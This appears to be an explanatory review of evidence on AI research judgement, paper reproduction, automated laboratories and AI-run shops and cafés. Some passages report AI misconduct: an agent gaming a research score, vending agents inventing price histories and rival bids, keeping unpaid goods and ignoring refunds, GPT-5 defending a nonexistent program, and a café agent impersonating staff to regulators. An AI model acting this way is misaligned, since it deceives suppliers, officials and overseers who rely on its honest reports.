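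A single agent's five experiments also cost only about $15 on average, including the cost of proposing them, so a laboratory could simply run them all.

Proposals can mislead people too. Kanke describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In the first, expert researchers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than other researchers' ideas. In the second, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and the model's advantage disappeared. Nobody has carried out the proposals in TASTE, so the preferences that models failed to predict there may be poor guides to which proposals would work.

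### Moments when a researcher took a detour

Anthropic tested its models' judgement using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its own researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a step that temporarily sent the work off course. It gave several models the session up to that moment and asked each to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51 per cent of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

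This doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each independently takes a wrong turn at one moment in five. If we look only at moments when the researcher went wrong, the model will do better 80 per cent of the time. Picking moments when the model went wrong would make the researcher look better. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not compare people and models on equal terms, and uses the researcher's choice only as a baseline for comparing models with one another.

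A second problem is that the judge knew the researcher's step had led to trouble but had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody had tried it. The database of refunds had the same gap. A suggestion may look good mainly because it differs from a step known to have failed. A Claude judge may also prefer reasoning that resembles its own.

The improvement from one model to the next is stronger evidence, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. Each score has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the 13-point rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Part of the rise could come from newer models writing suggestions that are more persuasive to a Claude judge.

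### Whole projects

AI agents have done best on research that software can score. In Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, agents recovered 97 per cent of a gap in performance, compared with 23 per cent for two researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, define the score as:

gap recovered = (score with weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

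Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model gets 80 per cent right after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 per cent right after training with only the weak model's help, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 75 per cent.

The researchers and the agents did not compete on equal terms. The two researchers tuned four existing methods, whereas the nine agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, shared their findings and could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring. Besides the problem, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different research direction to start from. A second team of agents without assigned directions made slower progress and ended with a lower score, because they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

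Some of the agents' high scores were also worthless. On a set of mathematical problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, so it could score well without using the weak model's supervision. Wen and colleagues recognised this as cheating and based the main result on a different task that was harder to cheat on. Recognising when a good score is not a real finding is an important part of research judgement, and in this project people did that.

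Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared newer agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The task was to train small models out of faults such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and proposed 30, covering seven faults. For each fault, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. For that reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

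They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, and giving each agent in a team a different human idea did not help either. This differs from what Wen and colleagues found, possibly because these agents began by surveying the literature, which may have supplied the variety that people had to provide in the earlier project.

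Agents did much worse when experts judged the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents did all the engineering and wrote two papers, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues read the full records of the agents' work and found that the agents had sometimes broken their instructions. Kanke cites the study as evidence that agents are poor at judging when they have enough evidence.

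Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. The original authors may also have marked the agents down for taking a different approach from their own. But they were probably better placed than anyone else to notice a conclusion that the experiments did not support.

Agents also do a growing share of the research at Anthropic. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on the research organisation Epoch AI's scale. At the highest level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would also identify the problem and decide what work was needed to solve it. Anthropic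 found no work at that level.

The 26 per cent therefore measures how much of the work Claude carries out. It provides little evidence about Claude's taste, because the person who writes the prompt may still make the most important choice. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and calculated it from its own records, including messages between staff. Kanke cites a separate assessment in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found no sign that any of four leading AI companies depended on agents to decide what to study or how to spend money.

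### How agents can succeed with poor taste

An agent needs much less taste if it can try many ideas and get a reliable score for each. Suppose that one idea in 50 is good and the agent has no way of telling which. If it can try only one, it has a 2 per cent chance of success. If it can test 150, the chance that at least one is good is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95

The studies gave AI systems very different amounts of feedback. A researcher whose ideas work one time in three would be excellent, but would still usually fail if given only one attempt. The agents' success in scored projects is therefore compatible with their near-random choices in TASTE.

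| Study | What the AI system chose | Feedback before the final verdict | Who or what gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two proposals | None | Researchers' preferences |
| Kanke | Five experiments and their ranking | None | Experimental results and AI judges |
| Wen and colleagues | Which methods to try | A score for every attempt | Answers that the agents could not see |
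| Kirgis and colleagues | How to investigate a question | Results of its own experiments | The original authors |

The verdicts also measure different things. A model that disagrees with researchers about an untested proposal gets no credit in TASTE even if it is right. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If they had used their own judgement to choose which ideas to test, they would have rejected some good ones. This counts against using researchers' preferences as the standard, at least where testing takes few resources.

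Search helps much less when each test is slow or expensive, as in most laboratory science, or when the score is a poor proxy. The agents' methods for weak supervision illustrate the second case, because a high score on one task did not show which methods would work elsewhere. One of their best methods improved results by only half a point, no more than noise, when Wen and colleagues tried it on a production-scale model. Another worked on mathematical problems but not on programming ones.

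Somebody also has to design the score, and Wen and colleagues expect this to replace proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in safety research. Designing a score is a problem of experimental design, and the models that Ho and colleagues tested approved most of the flawed designs they were given, so there is little reason yet to leave this work to models.

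## Whether models can recover the steps that papers leave out

Published accounts of similar work seldom tell a researcher everything she needs to make an experiment work. A machine-learning paper may give the formula for a new method without mentioning that the data have to be rescaled first. Such details are like the short lead in Collins's laser study, but an agent can look for them in other people's code, or run its own program and see what goes wrong.

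### Finding details in code

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system called PaperRepro that writes working code from a machine-learning paper. They borrow Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge but define each by what an agent needs before it can make a decision about the code:

- **Relational:** the papers that the target paper cites, with their code.
- **Somatic:** the error messages, logs and results from running its own code.
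- **Collective:** many implementations from the same field, and the results of running them.

A decision that the agent can make from the paper alone does not count as tacit. One example comes from PGL, a method for recommending items using their pictures and descriptions. In one step, PGL links each item to the items most like it, and the agent has to decide how to program this.

1. Five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers that have public code by how useful that code would be. The system keeps the few that rank best, with a penalty where the reviewers disagreed.
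2. The system divides the target method into parts and decides which existing code it can reuse, which it must adapt and what it must write from scratch. For PGL's linking step it finds two candidates. FREEDOM, an earlier method, has code that it can reuse unchanged, because the links stay fixed. Code from another method, LATTICE, updates the links and would need changing.
3. It gives each candidate a priority:

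priority = relevance + 0.15 if the code needs no changes

FREEDOM scores 0.45 plus a bonus of 0.15, for a total of 0.60. LATTICE scores 0.37, so FREEDOM would have won even without the bonus. The system picks FREEDOM's version, which matches PGL's official code.

4. The system runs its draft, compares the results with those in the paper, and repairs the code.
5. It consults a written list of common practices, which it compiled by reproducing 191 earlier papers. It kept a practice if it recurred in at least half of a group of similar papers and improved results on other papers. The first entries were basic programming rules, and later ones included training tricks and advice to simplify a design.

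Li and colleagues measure success by how far the new code's performance is from that of the official code:

performance gap = |official score − new score| ÷ the larger score

If the official code scores 0.80 and the new code 0.72, the gap is 10 per cent. Code that does not run has a gap of 100 per cent. On 40 recent papers, PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0 per cent, compared with 34.7 per cent for the best earlier system, which used the same language model. The next table gives PaperRepro's gap with one component removed at a time.

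| Version of PaperRepro | Recommendation papers | Time-series papers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without the analysis of related code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without the list of common practices | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the most relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and repairing the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running the code mattered most and related code least, although related code supplied more than 70 per cent of the first drafts in these two fields. Failing to select relevant papers hurt performance more than leaving out the analysis of related code. This may be because irrelevant code misleads the agent, but the selection of papers also determines which common practices the agent consults, so the two effects are hard to separate.

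Running the code would probably help less in new research, where there is no published result to aim for. PaperRepro had one, so it could keep changing the code until the numbers agreed, possibly for the wrong reason. But experts who read the code rated it 8.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.2 for the best earlier system, which suggests that PaperRepro was not just matching numbers.

### Tacit or merely omitted

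Most of what PaperRepro recovers seems to be information that papers merely omitted. The PGL researchers could have named the earlier code in a sentence. Li and colleagues call this relational knowledge, as Collins would, but their other two labels fit his terms less well. What they call somatic knowledge includes array dimensions and training schedule settings, which have nothing to do with bodily skill. What they call collective knowledge consists of practices that a language model could write in a list. The list also helped four other models, so it did not depend on anything peculiar to the model that compiled it. Knowledge in such a list is already explicit, whereas Collins doubts that people can make collective knowledge explicit at all.

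Their definition also depends on the reader. If a better model can work out a missing setting from the paper, the setting stops being tacit even though nobody has written anything new. This is reasonable for an engineer, who wants to know what to give the agent. But the definition leaves out any knowledge that the agent could not recover even with all three sources, so the study cannot measure how much of that knowledge exists.

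PaperBench, an earlier test, is another sign that people can state many of the missing details. Agents have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and they receive "an addendum with clarifications" with each paper, according to Inspect Evals' *PaperBench* page.

### Reproducing papers with and without the code

Reproducing a paper's results is much easier with the supplied code than from the text alone. The agent still has to install the right software and fix errors, but the code already contains the decisions that the paper omits. An agent with only the text has to make those decisions itself.

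Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, report that recent models have almost reached the top score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun code that is known to work. They tested four other models on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, as released. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce one result, such as an accuracy of 79.42 per cent at classifying images. Because the agent was given the target, a separate model checked the logs to confirm that the number came from a real experiment.

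| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the code | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

The strongest agent overall scored 41 per cent on papers with everything supplied and 12 per cent on those without code. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the two groups contain different papers, and those without code may be harder for other reasons.

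Some of the failures without code had causes other than missing details. In 38 of the 132 attempts, the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 24, it ran the wrong experiment. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually tested a piece against a figure in the paper before spending much computing time. Any textbook would recommend this, and the models have presumably read the advice many times, but in the weaker attempts they lacked the habit of following it. The agents that failed also gave up early, using only 29 per cent of their computing budget on average.

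Salunkhe and colleagues did not ask people to reproduce the same papers. In an earlier project, Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 per cent) without using the original code, but he worked on different papers and over a much longer time. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best agents available might do considerably better than those tested.

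Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger effort in 2026, a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another machine-learning conference. They verified at least one claim in 51 per cent of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12 per cent. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. A reproduction may therefore fail because the agent made a mistake, the paper has a fault or the paper omits an important detail, and it can be hard to tell which.

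### Training a model to fill the gaps

If agents lack good experimental habits, they might learn them by practice. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small model, Faraday, to replicate published figures. For each task, Faraday received a paper with one results figure removed and had an hour and a seventh of a computer chip to replicate it. The original experiment was often too large for these limits, so Faraday had to decide how to shrink it and still test the paper's claim. It left most of the programming to GPT-5.5. An AI judge scored each attempt on criteria including the result, the experimental design and honesty.

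Faraday was trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. On 68 further tasks, from papers that apply AI to other sciences, it beat both GPT-5.5 working alone and Claude Opus 4.8 60 per cent of the time. Faraday also used GPT-5.5 to write the code for these tasks, so much of the improvement probably came from how Faraday directed the work. It was more likely than the other models to implement the mechanism a paper proposed, and less likely to write code that simply produced the expected output.

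GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and it might have favoured some ways of working over others. Falck and colleagues checked its judgements against 117 rankings by 20 researchers. They told the researchers to rely on their own judgement so that the rankings would reflect tacit knowledge. The researchers also preferred Faraday's work where the judge did. A bigger worry is that the papers were well known and the agents had internet access, so the agents may have found or remembered some of the missing details. Even so, this is good evidence that training can improve how a model carries out an experiment, as well as what it knows about one.

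### A trial with laboratory novices

A wrong step shows up quickly in code but often doesn't in laboratory work, some of which also requires manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice helps people with almost no laboratory experience. The tasks modelled parts of producing a virus, because the researchers wanted to know whether AI could make dangerous biology easier.

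Researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups, one that could use only the internet and one that could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. With so few successes, the comparison is weak evidence of whether AI helped. At the observed completion rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

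An unplanned analysis combined the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. People with AI also got further through most of the work, including at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

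Tacit knowledge seems to have been less of an obstacle than expected in one task, while the models were unreliable on explicit knowledge in another. Experts had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, since people usually learn from a mentor how to avoid contamination and recognise healthy cells. But 55.3 per cent succeeded with the internet alone, and 68.8 per cent with AI. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. In the other task, the models often gave wrong explicit information about genetic sequences and materials, and a beginner could not easily spot the errors.

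Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and people may have become better at using them, but the trial did not estimate either effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for the most capable systems, particularly ones with extra tools or links to laboratory equipment. The trial also did not test experts, who can recognise bad advice. Its most lasting result may be that a model's high score on written biology questions is a poor guide to how much it helps a beginner in the laboratory.

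### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory replaces the beginner with software and machines. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The paper also points out that mistakes do more harm there than in conversation, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people.

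SAMPLE, a system that Jacob Rapp and colleagues described in 2024, designs, makes and tests proteins. Four copies of it searched in different ways for enzymes that could withstand more heat, but all found ones that stayed stable at temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the starting enzymes did. The software used its own measurements to learn which changes worked, without an expert's intuition.

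It did not have to learn physical skills, because engineers had already built sample handling into the machines. The same applies to laboratories that use language models. ChemCrow gives a language model 18 chemistry tools and has carried out selected syntheses, but within a workflow that experts designed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that language models make such laboratories more flexible but still depend on this engineering.

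A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders, comes closer to recovering what papers leave out. It starts with recipes based on the literature, identifies the products with X-rays, and tries other recipes if the first ones fail. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. For six of them, the literature-based recipes produced none of the target, and A-Lab found a better recipe by experiment.

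Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) disputed the results, arguing that the software had misread X-ray patterns and that many of the supposedly new materials were known compounds. In January 2026 the original researchers published a correction that revised their claims about which materials A-Lab had made and whether they were new. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore uses A-Lab only as evidence that the parts of such a laboratory can work together.

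SAMPLE's instruments gave a temperature, which is easy to interpret. An X-ray pattern may need an experienced researcher to read it, especially when a powder contains an unwanted second material, a problem that Bisht and colleagues say battery researchers know from practice. Some laboratories keep people involved in interpreting results. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes a system in which experts' feedback guides the software as it identifies which structures a material forms under different conditions.

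## What happens when AI systems run businesses

A shop is a clearer test of an AI system than most laboratories are, because its sales and bills show within weeks whether it is making money. Since 2025, AI agents have run vending machines, a shop and a café, and many more have run a simulated vending business. The real businesses mostly lost money or made very little. How they went wrong is more informative than the losses, because a shop can fail for many reasons unrelated to unwritten knowledge.

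### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early test in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, restocked the shop. The agent decided what to sell, set prices, looked for suppliers on the web and dealt with customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

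The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind, although the six-pack cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero that employees could get free from a fridge next to the shop, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When employees began asking for tungsten cubes, which are heavy novelty items, it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to the agent buying a large number of cubes and then selling them at a loss.

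The agent also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For the next phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which had been trained to be a shopkeeper. It gave the agent a web browser, a customer records system and a display of what the agent had paid for each item. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

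Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

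Customers could still fool the agents. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported a theft, the shopkeeper tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. They talked it into giving away all its stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

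### The Happy Hour

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of technology companies. Together the machines had brought in more than $14,000, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the AI agents running them had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. The report includes messages from one episode in which Claude Sonnet 4 was in charge.

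1. The agent started a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including expensive special orders.
2. A customer found nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.
3. Another customer, whom the report calls Ben, offered $1,000 for 1,000 of those credits. The agent took him to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have done no harm.
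4. Ben told it to do the sum properly. It worked out, correctly, that he wanted $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and called this "an incredible business investment".
5. Moments later it let Ben pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. It had now promised him about $49,000 of goods for nothing.
6. During the same promotion, a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent agreed to sell him one for $1.
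7. Somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent compared costs of about $493,345 with revenue of $40, and asked Andon Labs what to do. It ended up cancelling the orders.

The agent multiplied correctly in the fourth step and could estimate its costs as soon as somebody asked, so ignorance of prices does not explain this well. It could state the relevant facts but did not act on them, which is the reverse of tacit knowledge. A customer had also asked it to include a "trust" and a "business" score for each person in every message. It gave Ben ten out of ten for both, and Andon Labs thinks it was pursuing those scores more than profit.

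Andon Labs found that an agent often gets back on track if somebody reminds it of its profit goal and asks whether its plan is feasible. An experienced shopkeeper would have felt that something was wrong before doing any sums, and that feeling could be called tacit knowledge, but the reminder contains no knowledge of the vending trade. Somebody does have to notice that the agent needs reminding, and in these offices that was usually an Andon Labs employee or a kind customer.

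### A simulated year of vending

Real shops are slow to test and no two are alike, so Andon Labs also built a simulation. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Some suppliers try to exploit it, some deliveries never arrive, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages for September 2026:

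| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, as Futurism reported. The best score has nearly doubled since then. Each average comes from only five or six runs, and Opus 5's has a margin of about $2,100 either way, so the order of the lower three models is uncertain.

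A higher score may reflect fewer scruples as well as better business sense. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained with suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 making up rival bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in other recent Claude models and earned much less than earlier ones. This result makes the ranking a doubtful guide to which model knows most about business, although a single case does not prove that honesty caused the poor score.

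The deception is still evidence about know-how. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". People usually learn to bluff like this by haggling, but the models can do it even though Andon Labs didn't teach them to haggle. This doesn't show that they can tell when a real supplier is bluffing. A real supplier might also find out about the lie and refuse to deal with the model again.

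A simulation contains only the business knowledge that its authors wrote into it. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, explain in *Vending-Bench* (2025) how the original version decides what customers buy. Each product has a usual price, a usual number of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Leaving out adjustments for the weather, the season and the range of products, the rule is roughly:

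sales = usual sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − usual price) ÷ usual price)

Suppose a vending machine usually sells ten cans a day at $2 and the price elasticity of demand is −1.5. Raising the price by 20 per cent, to $2.40, cuts sales by 30 per cent, to seven cans. If each can costs $1 to stock, daily profit falls from $10 to $9.80. A model can discover this by trying a few prices. But the formula doesn't account for customers who walk past the machine because there is a free fridge beside it, as happened in Anthropic's office, or who pretend to represent a whole department to get a discount.

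### Comparisons with people

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Because people did not actually achieve this result, it shows how much the models could improve but very little about how they compare with a typical manager.

Backlund and Petersson tested one person on the original version. This person played for about five hours and finished with $844, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200. One attempt by a newcomer is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that most people would find a strategy worth $63,000 on their first try.

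*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), by Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues in Harvard Business Review, compared OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o with 344 people at running a car company in a simulation of the American market. The human players were students and senior executives from a bank in South Asia. Each round represented a year, and players tried to raise the company's value without a virtual board dismissing them. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including market share and profit. However, the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students, because it had optimised for normal conditions and coped badly with shocks such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic.

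The best-performing executives fell into much the same trap as GPT-4o. If experience of running a real organisation had helped in the game, they should have done better than students. They probably could not use most of what they knew, such as which colleagues to believe, because the game had no colleagues. GPT-4o's success is therefore some evidence of how well it can price and design products, but hardly any evidence of whether it has the unrecorded knowledge that Mintzberg's managers picked up in conversation.

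### A shop and a café with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of people. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and instructions to run the business. Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April, chose the stock and decoration and hired two workers. People signed the lease and helped with permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, then got one of the workers to come in at the last minute.

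In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from Andon Market's second week, the shop's agent writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks a "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Such accounts need checking, since GPT-5, in one of Andon Labs' vending machines, had described in detail a nonexistent program for filling online shopping baskets and stuck to its account when an employee challenged it.

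In August the agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and had to be reminded. The shop's finances also look poor. In April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) called it "reportedly profitable", but when the news site SFGate visited in September, it found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's summary. The rent alone is $90,000 a year.

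The Andon Café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, handles everything except making and serving the food and drink. It starts up about every half hour to deal with messages and make decisions. By early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) points out that most of the spending had been on one-time set-up costs, so these figures do not show that the café was failing.

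Its purchases were odd, though. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they labelled the "Hall of Shame".

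Some of these mistakes cost less than they sound. The agent also ordered 6,000 napkins, but the café's 50 to 80 daily customers would use those up in about two and a half to four months if each took one. Its irregular bread orders probably mattered more, because a café can't sell sandwiches on a day when it has no bread.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The table lists the most likely main cause of each failure and what fixed it or made it less common. Several failures have more than one cause.

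| Failure | Likely main cause | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Selling metal cubes at a loss | The agent did not check its costs | A display of costs and a compulsory price check |
| Bringing back discounts | Excessive compliance, weak memory | Better instructions; customers who grew tired of asking |
| Giving $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Excessive compliance | A question about finances |
| Agreeing to the onion contract | The agent did not look up the law | An employee who knew it |
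| Forgetting the lateness policy | Weak memory | A reminder |
| Ordering eggs without a stove | The agent could not see the kitchen | Staff who told it |
| Struggling with the lease and permits | No legal standing, and trouble with paperwork | People who signed and helped |
| Ignoring $100 for Irn-Bru | Possibly poor commercial judgement | Unknown |

Tacit knowledge of the trade seems to explain few of these failures. Project Vend stopped losing money in most weeks after Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures. None of the changes involved recordings of experienced shopkeepers or practice at keeping a shop. If the agent had mainly lacked a shopkeeper's unstated feel for prices, showing it what it had paid for stock should not have helped so much.

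This argument has two weak points. First, Anthropic made the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, and newer models may have practised business tasks during their general training. Second, the compulsory checks came from people who had watched the shop fail and knew which check was missing. Anthropic compares such procedures to "institutional memory", and they resemble the list of practices that consultants gave the Indian textile firms. People used their judgement to choose the checks, but once somebody had written them down, the agent could use them. In Collins's terms, the checks are relational knowledge, the easiest kind to supply.

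Excessive compliance is a better-supported explanation. Both Anthropic and Andon Labs attribute the discounts and giveaways to models' training as helpful assistants. A shopkeeper often has to refuse requests that a good assistant would grant. The later vending simulations suggest that developers can change this behaviour, though they may have overcorrected, since models that once gave goods away now cheat their suppliers.

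The role of memory is harder to assess. The forgotten lateness policy was clearly a memory failure, because the agent had written the rule itself. But in the original simulation, Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model broke down and when its context window filled up. Some models misread the state of a delivery and kept acting on the mistake, which more storage would not have prevented.

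Several of the café's failures happened because the agent wasn't physically there. Whether the kitchen has a stove is the kind of fact about time and place that Hayek had in mind. Anyone in the room knows it and can pass it on in one sentence. The agent also lacked legal standing, which is not a knowledge problem but may have led to worse behaviour. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

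That leaves the Irn-Bru offer and perhaps the bread. A good shopkeeper acts at once on an offer of $100 for a $15 drink, and she learns from her regular customers how much bread to stock on a wet Tuesday. An agent could learn how much to stock from a few months of sales records. Evaluating the Irn-Bru offer took no special knowledge, since a web search would have given the price, but the agent had to recognise that the offer was worth a search.

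### Hiring, trust, rivals and time

None of these tests compared the agent with a human manager running a similar shop. Many new shops and cafés lose money in their first months, so the losses alone do not show that an agent did worse than a person would have. The customers were also unusual. Some came out of curiosity, which probably raised sales, and Anthropic's employees deliberately tried to trick the agent, which few customers of an ordinary shop would do.

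The agents can carry out the steps of hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its agent posted advertisements, read applications, held telephone interviews and made offers. But nobody has measured whether agents choose good staff. The San Francisco worker's 17 late arrivals could mean that the agent hired badly or supervised badly. A manager on the premises would probably have noticed the pattern much sooner.

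Trust between staff and manager mattered little because Andon Labs formally employs the workers in San Francisco, guarantees their pay and steps in when necessary. They therefore depend on the agent far less than most employees depend on a boss. The baristas who use the Hall of Shame to mock their manager's purchases in front of customers may be enjoying an experiment, but in an ordinary café this would suggest that they had stopped taking the manager seriously.

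Competition between businesses has been tested only in simulation. In a version of Vending-Bench where models run vending machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The models competed only with one another, not with a shop that had known its customers for 20 years.

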